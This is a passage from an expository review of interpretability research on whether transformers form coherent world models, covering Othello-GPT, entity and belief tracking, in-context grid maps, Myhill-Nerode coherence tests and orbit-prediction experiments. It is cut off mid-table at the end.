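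The network doesn't rely only on its representation of the board to find legal moves. From about the middle of the game, it often has all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the complete board. This becomes more common towards the end, when fewer squares are empty and each is more likely to be a legal move, so a simpler rule may be enough. But the last row of the table shows that edits to the board still change the predictions in the second half of the game, and Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network runs several circuits in parallel. Other researchers have found local rules in Othello-GPT. These rules matter for whether its board is one coherent model, but the interventions show that the network uses the board whether or not it is.

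### A board that a smaller network ignores

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained smaller versions of Othello-GPT. Even a network with one layer and one attention head chose legal moves about 95 per cent of the time. A linear probe read "mine" and "yours" from one-layer networks about as accurately as from the first layer of the eight-layer network, where it was right for 91 per cent of squares. But when the researchers edited the one-layer networks' internal representation of the board, the predicted moves did not change to match. A network with four layers and one head per layer did respond to such edits.

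In the eight-layer network, edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. In the last two layers they had no effect on the predicted move, although the probe was 99.5 per cent accurate there. Hazineh and colleagues suggest that the network completes the board in the middle layers and computes its move from there. If so, the board can still be read from the later layers, but the network no longer needs it. In the one-layer network, the board may become readable too late to be used, because the only layer has already run by then.

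These negative results are weaker evidence than the positive ones. Hazineh and colleagues edited one layer at a time and averaged over 50 games, and a different edit might have had an effect. Still, the one-layer network shows that an accurate probe and good performance aren't enough to establish that the performance depends on what the probe finds.

### Boxes in a story

Othello-GPT is a small network trained only on Othello, and nearly every prediction it makes requires the state of the board. A general language model might process pages of text before a prediction requires the location of a particular jar. In the 2021 experiment with beakers, Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas looked for representations of such situations in language models, and their probe beat its baseline only moderately. The Othello researchers therefore describe the state of the situation as "at least weakly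 encoded".

In 2023 Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster published a harder task. The text lists the contents of seven boxes and then describes changes, such as someone putting a watch into Box 1, removing a jar from Box 2 and moving an apple from Box 0 to Box 1. The model has to complete the sentence "Box 1 contains the". If Box 1 held a peach at the start, the correct answer is the peach, the watch and the apple. Language models had some success at this task, and training on computer code improved their performance considerably.

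In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) investigated how models keep track of which box each object is in. A model could update a table of all seven boxes as it reads, or it could collect the relevant information only after reading the question. To distinguish the two, they trained linear probes on the activation at the last word before the answer in Meta's CodeLlama-13B. One set of probes predicted which box each object was in, and another predicted only whether an object was in the box named in the question.

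For objects that the text had mentioned, the probes for all the boxes were right less than 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 12 per cent for guessing. The probes for the box that the question asked about were right almost 90 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The model also did not work through the changes one at a time from layer to layer. If it had, the box's earlier contents should have been readable in earlier layers than its final contents, but both were most readable at around the same layers. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model collects the relevant objects in parallel once it reaches the question. They suspect that it does not need a table because the text names each object whenever it moves.

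A third set of probes accurately detected whether the text had mentioned an object at all. So the peach, the watch and the jar are all available to the model as concepts at this point, but the activation does not show which box each is in. The same concepts would be available if the jar were in Box 1 and the watch in Box 2, so a model of the situation must also contain the links between particular objects and places. In CodeLlama these links seem to remain spread over the earlier tokens until a question makes some of them relevant.

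The shortcut can cause mistakes. When an object is removed from a box, the model attaches a tag that suppresses the object's name everywhere, not only for the box it came from. If a jar is removed from Box 2 and later put into Box 5, such a tag could keep the model from naming the jar when asked about Box 5. Tang and colleagues used the tag to predict new kinds of mistakes, found that the models make them, and partly corrected them by cancelling the tag. This is good evidence that the models use the tag, but it acts as a rule about which words to avoid, which only partly matches what happens to an object taken out of a box.

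### What Carla believes about the cup

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied how a model keeps such links apart. In one of their stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model has to answer what Carla believes the cup contains, or say that she doesn't know if the question is about Bob's bottle. Llama-3-70B-Instruct got 95.7 per cent of such questions right, and the researchers analysed only those. They call the mechanism a lookback, and it works as follows:

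1. The model gives each character, object and drink a label for its order of appearance. Bob, the bottle and the beer are each "first" of their kind, and Carla, the cup and the coffee are each "second".
2. Attention copies the labels of the character and the object into the activation at the drink. The activation at "coffee" now contains an address, "second character, second object", next to its own label, "second drink".
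3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, attention copies their labels into the activation at the last token, where they act as a pointer.
4. The pointer matches the address at "coffee", so their dot product is high and an attention head brings the label "second drink" to the last token.
5. Another lookback uses this label to fetch the word "coffee" itself.

To test this account, Prakash and colleagues used a second version of the story in which Carla's sentence comes first. They replaced the activations at "beer" and "coffee" in the original with the activations at the same words in the second version. The words stayed in place, but "beer" now had the labels of the second character and object, and "coffee" those of the first. The model's answer changed from "coffee" to "beer", most reliably when they replaced activations in layers 33 to 38. A model that simply connected Carla with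 coffee would still have answered "coffee".

In another experiment, the researchers swapped the activations of the characters and objects between two versions. When they let the change spread through the whole network, the answer stayed the same, because the address and the pointer changed together and still matched. When they froze the activations at the drinks, the address stayed the same while the pointer changed, and the answer flipped. These two results are hard to explain unless the model compares the two copies.

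If the story says that Bob can see what Carla does, the model creates a further label for that relation and uses it to retrieve information about Carla when answering questions about Bob. The lookback therefore gives a language model a usable link between a particular character, cup and drink, which a fixed arrangement of concepts cannot provide. However, the labels refer to order in the text, so they are more like index entries than a picture of a restaurant.

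### A grid built from the prompt

The box and drink experiments show models using particular links. Other experiments test whether a model can build a whole map from its prompt and then use it. In *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"), Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) arranged 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "milk", on a four-by-four grid. They generated a long list of words by repeatedly moving from a word to a random neighbour. Llama 3.1 8B received only the list and had to predict the next word. Any neighbour of the last word counted as correct.

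After about 1,400 words, the model's average activations for the 16 words formed a recognisable grid in the two dimensions with the most variation. The researchers also put the days of the week on a ring in a scrambled order. The usual circle from Monday to Sunday stayed in the first two dimensions, and the scrambled ring appeared in the third and fourth. With enough context, the model's predictions followed the scrambled order.

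Park and colleagues used the Dirichlet energy to measure how well the activations fit the grid. It is the sum of the squared distances between the activations of neighbouring words. The energy is low when neighbours on the grid have similar activations, although it would also be zero if all 16 activations were identical. As the list grew, the energy reached its minimum shortly before the predictions began to improve rapidly, which suggested that the model first works out the map and then uses it to predict. In a preliminary intervention, changing the activations along the main dimensions of the map also affected how well the model predicted neighbours.

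### Copying as an alternative explanation

A model can solve the task more easily, without representing the grid. If "bird" has followed "apple" before, the two words are neighbours, and the model can predict "bird" the next time "apple" appears. Language models contain attention heads that do this. Previous-token heads copy information about each word into the activation at the next word. Induction heads then attend to words that earlier followed the current one and raise their probability. Andy Arditi argues in the ICLR blog post *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* that these two kinds of head explain the predictions, and that the grid in the activations is a by-product.

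He disabled different heads by setting their outputs to zero. Normally the model gives about 90 per cent of its probability to correct neighbours. This fell to about 40 per cent when he disabled the 32 strongest induction heads and to about 30 per cent when he disabled the 32 strongest previous-token heads. Disabling 32 random heads left it at about 85 per cent. The grid kept its shape without the induction heads but lost it without the previous-token heads.

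Previous-token heads could produce the grid by mixing each word with its neighbours. In a toy model, Arditi gave every word a random vector and added the average of its neighbours' vectors:

new vector = own vector + average of the neighbours' vectors

Random vectors with thousands of entries are almost at right angles to one another, so we can assume that the dot product of any two is 0 and that each has length 1. In the grid, "apple" is in a corner next to "bird" and "house", and "bird" has three neighbours, including "apple". The new vector for "apple" contains half of "bird", and the new vector for "bird" contains a third of "apple". Their dot product is therefore 1/2 + 1/3, or about 0.83. For "apple" and "phone", in opposite corners, it is still 0. One round of mixing was enough to produce a clear grid in Arditi's plots, although the toy model does not predict the next word.

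This shows that a grid can arise without serving a purpose, but not that the grid in Llama did. As Arditi acknowledges, real attention heads transform a vector before adding it, and mixing alone doesn't explain why the grid becomes visible only late in the list when the previous-token heads are active from the start. Park and colleagues had also found that simple recall, which assumes that the model gets a word right once it has occurred once or twice, didn't reproduce the two phases in which accuracy rises, first slowly and then fast. But induction heads need not follow the same curve as perfect recall, so the comparison doesn't rule them out.

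Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that the model does both. They mixed walks on a grid of 16 words with walks on a ring of the same words. When each made up half of the text, the activations contained both shapes, in separate dimensions. They then copied the activation at the last word of a grid prompt into a ring prompt. In late layers, this transferred almost all the preference for grid neighbours and raised the scores of grid neighbours that had never appeared side by side in the ring prompt.

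The second result has a simpler explanation than a map. The pasted activation comes from a prompt in which those grid neighbours did appear side by side, so it may already contain predictions that the model copied from there. Pasting it after the last layer would transfer the whole prediction, however the model arrived at it. The evidence for a change in the geometry is also weaker than the paper suggests. Its measure of distance between neighbours, where lower is better, rose from 0.785 to 0.828 as the ring text grew longer, which is well within the reported spread of 0.076.

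In a separate and more informative intervention, Kowalyshyn and colleagues averaged the difference between grid and ring activations over many prompts and added the resulting vector to the activations for new ring prompts. This recovered about 45 per cent of the difference in preference between the two graphs, while random vectors of the same length and vectors computed from shuffled labels had almost no effect. So the model uses some general information about which graph the prompt is based on. The vector was much less effective for neighbours that had never appeared together, where a map should have helped most.

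### When the same map has to serve another task

Lepori and colleagues tested whether models can use these arrangements for anything besides continuing the list. They studied three of Google's Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B, an open model from the research institute Ai2. In one condition, the list was at the start of the model's own answer, and the model only had to continue it. In the other, the list was in the user's message, so a few formatting tokens and the start of a new turn separated it from the answer. The activations matched the grid about equally well in both conditions, perhaps slightly better in the second, but the models were reliable only in the first.

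In another task, the models read the list and then pairs of words that followed a rule, such as "the second word is two squares below the first", and had to apply the rule to a new word. The two words in a pair were never adjacent in the list, so the models couldn't solve the task by copying. The best scores, on the four-by-four grid, were around 40 per cent. When the prompt instead gave the coordinates of every word, some models scored over 75 per cent. The models could therefore often work out the rule, but they couldn't reliably apply it to the map visible in their activations.

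One reason may be that the map was weaker where the model needed it. When a word from the list reappeared among the examples of the rule, its activation matched the grid less well than it had in the list. Attention at a given layer can use only what earlier tokens contain at that layer, so the early layers of a later token cannot use a map that forms in late layers. Lepori and colleagues suggest that making this information available to earlier layers might help, but they did not test it.

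They also gave the task to models that write out their reasoning before they answer, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. These did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. Both Gemini models solved the task perfectly, however, when the prompt stated the layout. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Researchers outside the companies can't inspect the activations of such models, so they couldn't tell whether a correct answer came from an internal map or from coordinates the model worked out in its written reasoning.

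### What would settle it

The interventions on the eight-layer Othello-GPT leave little doubt that it uses its representation of the board. Researchers have shown that general language models use particular links and labels, but the evidence that they use whole maps is much weaker. Kowalyshyn and colleagues plan to disable individual heads in the layers where their interventions worked, and to repeat the tests on larger models. For the grid of words, the most useful experiment would separate the map from the copying. Arditi's intervention could not do this, because disabling the previous-token heads damages both. A researcher would have to remove the arrangement of the grid from the activations and keep the information about which word followed which. If the predictions stayed as good as before, the network would not be using the map for this task.

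A stronger test would be to edit one fact and then ask several questions that depend on it. In the box task, one could change an activation so that the jar is in Box 5 instead of Box 2, then ask where the jar is, what Box 5 contains, whether Box 2 is empty, and what Box 1 would contain if someone emptied Box 5 into it. Some of the questions should come a few paragraphs later. The edit should be made before the layers that produce the answer, so that it cannot just insert the right word, and random edits of the same size should not have the same effect. If all the answers changed together, the model would be using a representation of the situation, but if only the first changed, the edit would have altered a single association.

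The same test would suit Llama's map of the world, since Gurnee and Tegmark intervened on dates, not places. A researcher could edit the activation for an obscure town in southern Italy, shifting it along the directions the probe found to a position in northern Norway. If the network uses the map, the edit should change its answers about the town's distance from Rome, its winters and the length of its days in June, even though the probe was trained only on latitude and longitude.

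## Whether the representations form one coherent model

The interventions on Othello-GPT showed that its predictions depend on an internal board, but not how the network works out what is on each square. It might apply the rules of the game generally, or combine hundreds of local rules that each cover a few squares and are sometimes wrong. Some critics think networks mostly do the latter, and that what looks like one model of the world is really a large collection of such rules.

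### Local rules in Othello-GPT

In 2024 a group of student researchers, in a training programme created by Neel Nanda, looked for the steps by which Othello-GPT computes its board. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025), Melanie Mitchell describes two of the rules they found:

1. If someone has just played on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 belong to the player who made that move.
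2. If B4 does not come before A4 in the list of moves, then B4 is empty.

Rule 1 is only a rule of thumb. If Black plays on A4 while B4 and C4 are white and D4 is black, the two white discs flip, so the rule is right about all three squares. But Black may instead play on A4 to capture discs along a diagonal, while B4, C4 and D4 are all white and E4 is empty. Then nothing in the row flips, and the rule's prediction of three black discs is wrong. Rule 2 is reliable at the moment someone plays on A4, but it covers only one square.

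When some rules make mistakes, other rules have to outweigh them. The students found that the network's estimate for a square often rises and falls from layer to layer before it reaches the right answer. They concluded that Othello-GPT probably computes its board from many independent rules, though they could not exclude the possibility that it also contains one general algorithm. Their report was interim, and Mitchell knew of no peer review when she wrote about it.

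Mitchell compares a network that uses a collection of rules for particular squares to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions fairly well by adding circles to circles. Such rules would be hard to use for new questions or to adapt to a ten-by-ten board.

However, an eight-layer transformer could hardly compute the board by replaying the game in order, which is the most obvious method. Each flip depends on earlier flips, so replaying up to 60 moves would take far more sequential steps than eight layers allow. The network also can't start from the finished board of the previous move, because that board forms too late for the early layers of the next token to read. It has to work out each position from the list of moves, mostly in parallel, and many small checks are a sensible way to do that. Even an ordinary Othello program would look like a series of small checks to someone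 who inspected it one instruction at a time. The use of local rules therefore doesn't settle whether the resulting board is coherent. Researchers can investigate that by testing whether the network treats the same position the same way however the game reached it.

### Two routes to the same corner

Suppose a town has three corners, A, B and C, and three two-way streets. One street runs east from A to B, another north from B to C, and the third north-east from A to C.

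| Route from A | Ends at | Legal next turns |
|---|---|---|
| East | B | West, north |
| East, north | C | South, south-west |
| North-east | C | South, south-west |

The last two routes end at the same corner, so every continuation that is legal after one must be legal after the other. The routes "east" and "north-east" end at different corners, so some continuation, such as "west", must be legal after only one of them.

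In the late 1950s, John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved the general version of this for any system with a finite number of states in which the current state and the next token determine the next state. In the simplest such system, two histories lead to the same state exactly when they allow the same continuations. A driver who knew every legal continuation of every route would therefore have all the information in the street map without having seen it.

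*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turned the theorem into a test. Researchers had usually checked only whether a network's most probable next token was legal. A network that always gets the full set of legal next tokens right must have recovered the whole system, but one that is nearly always right may have recovered almost nothing. The paper's example is a simplified Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. With 1,000 rows, a program that ignores the game and treats all seven columns as equally likely still picks a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions. It makes mistakes only once a column is full, so a test has to look at longer continuations.

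In their test, a network accepts a continuation if it gives every token in it a probability above a threshold, usually 0.01. They use this to define two measures:

- Compression: take two histories that lead to the same state. The network passes if it accepts the same continuations after both, and the score is the share of pairs that pass.
- Distinction: take two histories that lead to different states, and find the shortest continuations that are legal after only the first. Recall is the share of these that the network also accepts after only the first. Precision is the share of the differences the network draws that are real.

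Suppose a network accepts "west", "north" and "east" after the route "east", which leads to B, and "north", "south" and "south-west" after the route "north-east", which leads to C. The single turns that are legal from B but not from C are "west" and "north". The network separates the two corners by "west" but accepts "north" at both, so its recall is one half. It also accepts "east" from B, where no street runs east. Only one of the two differences it draws is real, so its precision is also one half.

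### Taxi rides in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied the measures to transformers trained from scratch on taxi routes. Their map of Manhattan had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave the start and destination of a ride, followed by directions such as "north" or "south-west". One transformer learned from shortest paths between real pick-up and drop-off points, another from shortest paths with simulated traffic, and a third from 91 million random walks. The state consists of the taxi's current intersection and its destination.

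Between 96 and 99 per cent of the three networks' routes for new journeys were valid, and 97 per cent of the routes from the network trained on shortest paths were the shortest possible. The table gives the networks' scores on other tests, where 1 is perfect. For the last column, the researchers replaced three-quarters of the turns with random legal ones, as if the driver kept meeting roadworks, always leaving a valid route to the destination.

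| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe for current intersection | Compression | Distinction: precision / recall | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 / 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 / 0.24 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.74 |

Even a few detours made the networks trained on shortest paths much less reliable. When one turn in a hundred was a random legal one, the share of valid routes fell from 99 to 69 per cent for the network trained without traffic. With one in ten, it fell to 8 per cent. On ordinary routes, the probe had read the taxi's current intersection from the activations in over 90 per cent of cases, but this information was evidently not enough for the network to recover after an unexpected turn.

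The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by each network's routes. Their algorithm started with the real intersections, used real streets wherever it could, and invented the rest. The map for the random-walk network contained streets labelled "north-west" that led east, and others that would need flyovers. As a control, the researchers added random errors to routes from the true map until errors were as common as in the network's routes. The map drawn from these altered routes was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors were not just random departures from a correct map.

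The compression scores make the networks look somewhat worse than they are. The researchers generated 30 complete continuations from each network after one history in a pair, and the pair failed if even one turn was unacceptable after the other history. When they compared only the next turn, the random-walk network passed every time. The networks trained on shortest paths also had low recall because a legal turn away from the destination never appears on a shortest path, so a network that imitates its training data well should give that turn a low probability. The detour test is less open to these objections, since it requires only a valid route.

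*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) argues that the reconstructed map may not match the one inside the network. A network could contain an accurate street map and still give impossible directions if the mechanisms that locate it on the map or choose the next turn go wrong. Researchers cannot tell a bad map from bad navigation by the routes alone, so they have to look inside the network. Even if the map is accurate, a network that cannot use it after a detour still lacks much of what people want from a world model.

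### One version of Othello-GPT passes

Vafa and colleagues ran the same tests on two versions of Othello-GPT, one trained on random games and one on championship games. In the detour test, they replaced one move in ten with a random legal move.

| Training games | Compression | Distinction: precision / recall | Legal games, no detours | Legal games, one move in ten replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
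| Random | 0.98 | 0.99 / 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 / 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

The version trained on random games behaves almost as if it had the true board. The students found their local rules in this kind of network, so a network can apparently build a coherent board from individually unreliable rules. The objection that it contains "only heuristics" is then about how it computes the board, and matters mainly if the rules fail in new situations.

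However, the near-perfect compression score provides little evidence about positions after forty moves. To find two games that reach the same board, the researchers simulated 1,000 random games and looked for boards that occurred in at least two of them. Random games soon diverge, so most of these boards must come from the first few moves. The detour test does cover whole games.

The failure of the championship version is also hard to interpret. That network trained on far fewer games than the random version, and strong players rarely make certain legal moves. A network that imitates them may give a legal but foolish move a probability below the threshold even if it represents the board correctly. But imitation cannot explain why the network starts to suggest illegal moves after a detour. Vafa and colleagues conclude that networks recover more of the structure when trained on random data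 than on real data. Since the two datasets also differ in size, the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from randomness.

### Seating puzzles for language models

To test general language models as well, the researchers used puzzles about three people in three seats. The state is the set of seating arrangements that the statements so far allow. For example, "Ana is in seat 1 and Ben is in seat 2" leaves the same single arrangement as "Ben is in seat 2 and Cal is in seat 3", so a coherent model should accept the same further statements after either.

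GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 for compression and 0.56 for distinction recall. Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion weights had the best compression score, 0.53, and solved 98 per cent of the puzzles.

These scores reflect both incoherence and ordinary mistakes. The test used five further statements for each pair of histories, and one conflict was enough for failure. Suppose a model understood the puzzles but got one answer in ten wrong at random. It would contradict itself about a given statement with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and it would avoid conflict on all five only 0.82⁵, or about 37 per cent, of the time. A fairer test would repeat each question several times and count only systematic differences. The models tested are also several generations old, so their scores are no guide to current models.

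Coherence is even harder to test in text that isn't a puzzle. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) argues that even a probabilistic version of these measures would not suit open-ended tasks, which have no single correct answer. For example, a story in formal prose and a story in slang may both leave Anna's keys in the same drawer, but a good model should continue them in different words. A coherence test for language therefore has to compare what the continuations imply about the situation.

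### What a network learns from a few examples

The Myhill-Nerode measures test a trained network on its original task, while *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests how it learns a new one. Any learner that generalises from a few examples has to favour some patterns over others, and this tendency is called its inductive bias. A network that had learned the true states of a system should generalise by state, so what it learns about one game of Othello should carry over to any other game that reached the same board position.

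One of their systems is a line of five positions. The tokens are "left", "right" and "stay", and every sequence starts at position 1. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end at position 2, while "right, right" ends at position 3. The researchers pre-train a network to predict legal moves. They then give each position a random label, 0 or 1, train a copy of the network on 100 labelled examples and record its answers for other sequences. They repeat this with 100 sets of labels, starting from the same pre-trained network each time. Four rounds might look like this (invented answers):

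| Round | right, right, left (position 2) | right, stay (position 2) | right, right (position 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The network respects states if it gives the same answer to sequences that end in the same state. Here it does so in three rounds out of four, and round 3 is a mistake whatever the labels were. It distinguishes states if its answers to sequences that end in different states are not tied together. Its answers to "right, stay" and "right, right" differ in two rounds out of four, which is what random labels should produce. In symbols:

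respecting = P(same answer | same state)

distinguishing = 1 − P(same answer | different states)

A network needs to do well on both scores, because one that always output 1 would score perfectly for respecting states but wouldn't distinguish any of them. Both scores are rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

On the line of five positions, the transformer scored 0.48 for respecting and 0.68 for distinguishing, although its preferred next move was always legal. An LSTM, an older design that updates a running state as it reads, scored 0.78 and 0.92. On Othello, the pre-trained transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62, while a transformer that started from random weights and was trained on the same small tasks scored 0.71 and 0.84, so pre-training on Othello did not improve either score.

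This may be partly because networks merge states that have the same legal next moves. Two different Othello boards can allow exactly the same moves, and all the networks tended to give such boards more similar answers than other pairs of boards. When the researchers trained another type of network to output the whole board, it often got squares wrong but still implied the right set of legal moves, so it seemed to recover just enough of the board for the task it had first been trained on.

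These tests and the accurate linear probes for Othello-GPT measure different things, so their results need not conflict. Two boards that differ in one disc have similar activations, because the network represents the squares along separate directions. After training on only 100 examples, a network will tend to give similar activations the same label, even if it represents both boards correctly. A low score for distinguishing states is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't represent the board. A low score for respecting states is stronger evidence of a problem, because the network should give the same answer whenever the board is the same.

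The same paper also reports a more favourable result. Networks were trained to predict which colour had more discs, which depends only on the board. The transformer pre-trained on Othello moves got 96 per cent right, compared with 75 per cent for one that started from random weights. Pre-training had clearly taught it something about the board that it could use for another task.

### Orbits without a law of gravity

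For the best-known experiment in the paper, the researchers simulated ten million solar systems with up to ten planets each. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the planets' next positions, and it did so almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits well by treating them as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the Sun (mass m₂) and a planet (mass m₁) at distance r:

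F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

G is a constant, and doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network had learned Newton's law of gravitation or could only predict orbits, as Kepler could. They fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, giving it the true force at one per cent of the points. Its predictions for the remaining points were poor.

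They then fine-tuned the model on the strength of the force in thousands of other systems and used symbolic regression, a search through possible formulas, to find one that matched the model's predictions. The search found a different law in each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not include distance. As a control, they gave a very simple learner the true masses, positions and velocities. The same search then found Newton's law in all five samples, so the data and the method were good enough to reveal it.

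The researchers conclude that the network relies on separate rules of thumb for separate tasks. Two papers from early 2026 challenge this conclusion in different ways.

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that fine-tuning destroyed what it was supposed to measure. They repeated the experiment and compared the fine-tuned network with a linear probe on the original, frozen one. On new solar systems, the probe's predictions of the force had a correlation of 0.91 with the true values, compared with 0.05 for the fine-tuned network's predictions. A probe on the raw positions reached only 0.45, so the network had added something useful. After fine-tuning, speed and distance were harder to read from the neurons that changed most, while mass was as easy to read as before. Internò and colleagues suggest the training examples were too narrow, because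 all of them came from systems with a star of the same mass.

That may explain the inaccurate forces in our solar system, but the strange formulas came from fine-tuning on thousands of systems with stars of different masses. The probe's success is also weaker evidence for Newton's law than it seems. Internò and colleagues derive a bound showing that if a network of this type predicts the next position well, smooth physical quantities must be at least roughly readable from it. A network that continued ellipses without using any law of force would also predict well, so it might pass the same test. When they searched for formulas themselves, they found a 1/r² term together with another term that they treat as noise.

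*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) accepts the negative result and attributes it to how the network received its data. The original experiment divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own token, with a random starting vector. The network had to learn from examples that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. It learned this only roughly, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. Without accurate distances, it could hardly represent a force that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues instead used ordinary coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up.

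They also varied how many past positions the network was given. Suppose a planet moves from (0.98, −0.20) to (1.00, 0) in one time step. Without gravity, it would repeat that movement and arrive at (1.02, 0.20). The pull of the sun, which is at (0, 0), shifts it 0.04 sunward to (0.98, 0.20). Two positions are enough for this calculation if the network can compute the pull. With a hundred positions, it can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve.

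| Past positions available | R² of probes for the force | R² of probes for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues call the networks Newtonian and Keplerian. The Keplerian one predicted more accurately, so a network that predicts better is not necessarily closer to the underlying law. Their test was simpler than the original, with a single planet and a sun whose pull never varied. They did not show that a network can learn how the force depends on mass.

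Their result also affects how to interpret a failed test. A network that represents ellipses precisely has a coherent model of orbits, but it would fail a test for Newton's states. As Vafa and colleagues acknowledge, the inductive-bias probe always compares a network with a world model the researcher has chosen, so a bad score could mean that the network has no single model or that it has a different one.

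### How far the charge extends

Defenders of language models can reply that the networks in these experiments were small and had a single task. A network trained only on taxi routes needs to learn only enough to continue them. A large language model is trained on street directions, maps described in words, arguments about traffic and much else, and one shared representation of a city might help it predict all this text better than separate rules would. This is plausible, but a larger network also has more room for separate rules. The best evidence would come from experiments on large models, and there is little of it.

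In 2025, Vafa and colleagues ran a small test on three reasoning models, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, they gave the models a planet's path and ten values of the force, and asked them to fill in the rest. Most of the answers were poor. However, the prompt did not say that the values were forces, so even a model that could apply Newton's law would first have had to infer that it was relevant.

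People also combine rules with models. A commuter may usually just turn left at the bakery, but use a rough idea of the town's layout when the road is closed. Mitchell accepts that people do this, but she suspects that we cannot memorise nearly as many specific rules as a language model can. Our limited memory and energy, together with a changing environment, may force us to find more general models. If she is right, larger networks could become better at prediction without becoming more coherent, unless something in their training rewards coherence.

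Training choices seem to matter. A taxi network trained on random walks was more robust than one trained on shortest paths, and Liu and colleagues changed which physical quantities a network represents by shortening its context. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that a training method based on predicting the network's next internal state produced a more accurate implicit map of Manhattan than ordinary next-token training. Different routes to the same state led to identical continuations in 71 per cent of cases, the best result among the methods compared, and the network also handled detours best. The 71 per cent isn't directly comparable with Vafa and colleagues' 0.50, because it covers only the continuations the network produces, not all those it would accept. But the result does show that transformers aren't inevitably incoherent.

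### Mitchell's verdict and later work

The non-linear probes in the original Othello study did not convince Mitchell, but the linear ones changed her mind, and she and some collaborators tried and failed to disprove the new findings. She accepts that Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board affects its predictions. Even so, she concluded in 2025 that claims of abstract world models in language models are "not yet supported by strong evidence", because the networks trained on games and mazes may rely on large collections of local rules.

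Work since then has mostly weakened the case against world models and added little to the case for them. Internò and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and *World Modeling in Transformers* all deal with networks trained for a narrow task, so Mitchell's verdict on general language models still stands. But the failures of the taxi and orbit networks are now weak evidence that large models will fail in the same way.

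### A coherence test for large models

A convincing test would take the idea of two routes to one corner and apply it to a current large model. Researchers could write pairs of stories that reach the same situation through different events and wording. For example, Anna might move her keys from the drawer to her coat in one story and leave them in the coat all along in the other. Other pairs would be almost identical but reach different situations. The model would answer the same twenty questions after each story, including some that require several steps, such as what Anna would find in the drawer if she left the coat at work. Asking each question many times would separate random errors from systematic differences.

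The researchers would also need to look inside the language model, because they can't tell from its answers alone whether it has a bad model of the situation or uses a good one badly. They could take two stories that reach the same situation by different routes and copy the activations that seem to represent that situation from one story into the other. If the language model has one coherent model of the situation, all its answers should stay the same. A language model that relies on separate rules might also pass this test in familiar situations, so some stories should follow rules that are new to it, such as a story about a house where every drawer empties itself at noon.

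For Othello-GPT, the students proposed a more direct check: rebuilding the network by hand from the local rules they had found. If the copy made the same rare mistakes as the original on new positions, the rules would be a good explanation of how the network computes its board. Positions where many rules are wrong at once would be especially informative, because a collection of rules should fail on them but a general algorithm should still get them right.

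## Whether language models can predict the effects of actions

A map of cities shows where things are, and the board inside Othello-GPT shows the position after the moves so far. To predict the effect of an action, a system has to work out the next state from a state like these. A language model could do this in two ways. It could write down each step ("After the first move the robot is in the hall") and read its own text back from the context window, or it could compute the outcome inside its activations before writing anything. Either method could give the right prediction, but only the second would show that the activations themselves work as a simulator.

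### Beliefs about a hidden state

The vacuum cleaner that lost its camera had to keep track of how likely it was to be in each room. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether the activations of a transformer trained only to predict the next token contain such probabilities.

Their main experiment used a process with three hidden states. At each step, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to one of the other two with probability 0.05 each, then prints one letter. State 1 prints A with probability 0.85, and B and C with probability 0.075 each. In the same way, state 2 mostly prints B and state 3 mostly prints C.

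An observer who knows these rules but sees only the letters starts with a belief of one third in each state. If the first letter is A, the beliefs become 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. If the second letter is B, the observer adjusts these beliefs for the hidden move, multiplies each by the chance that its state would print B, and then divides each product by their total, about 0.163.

| State | Belief after A | After the hidden move | Chance of printing B | Product | Belief after A, B |
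|---|---|---|---|---|---|
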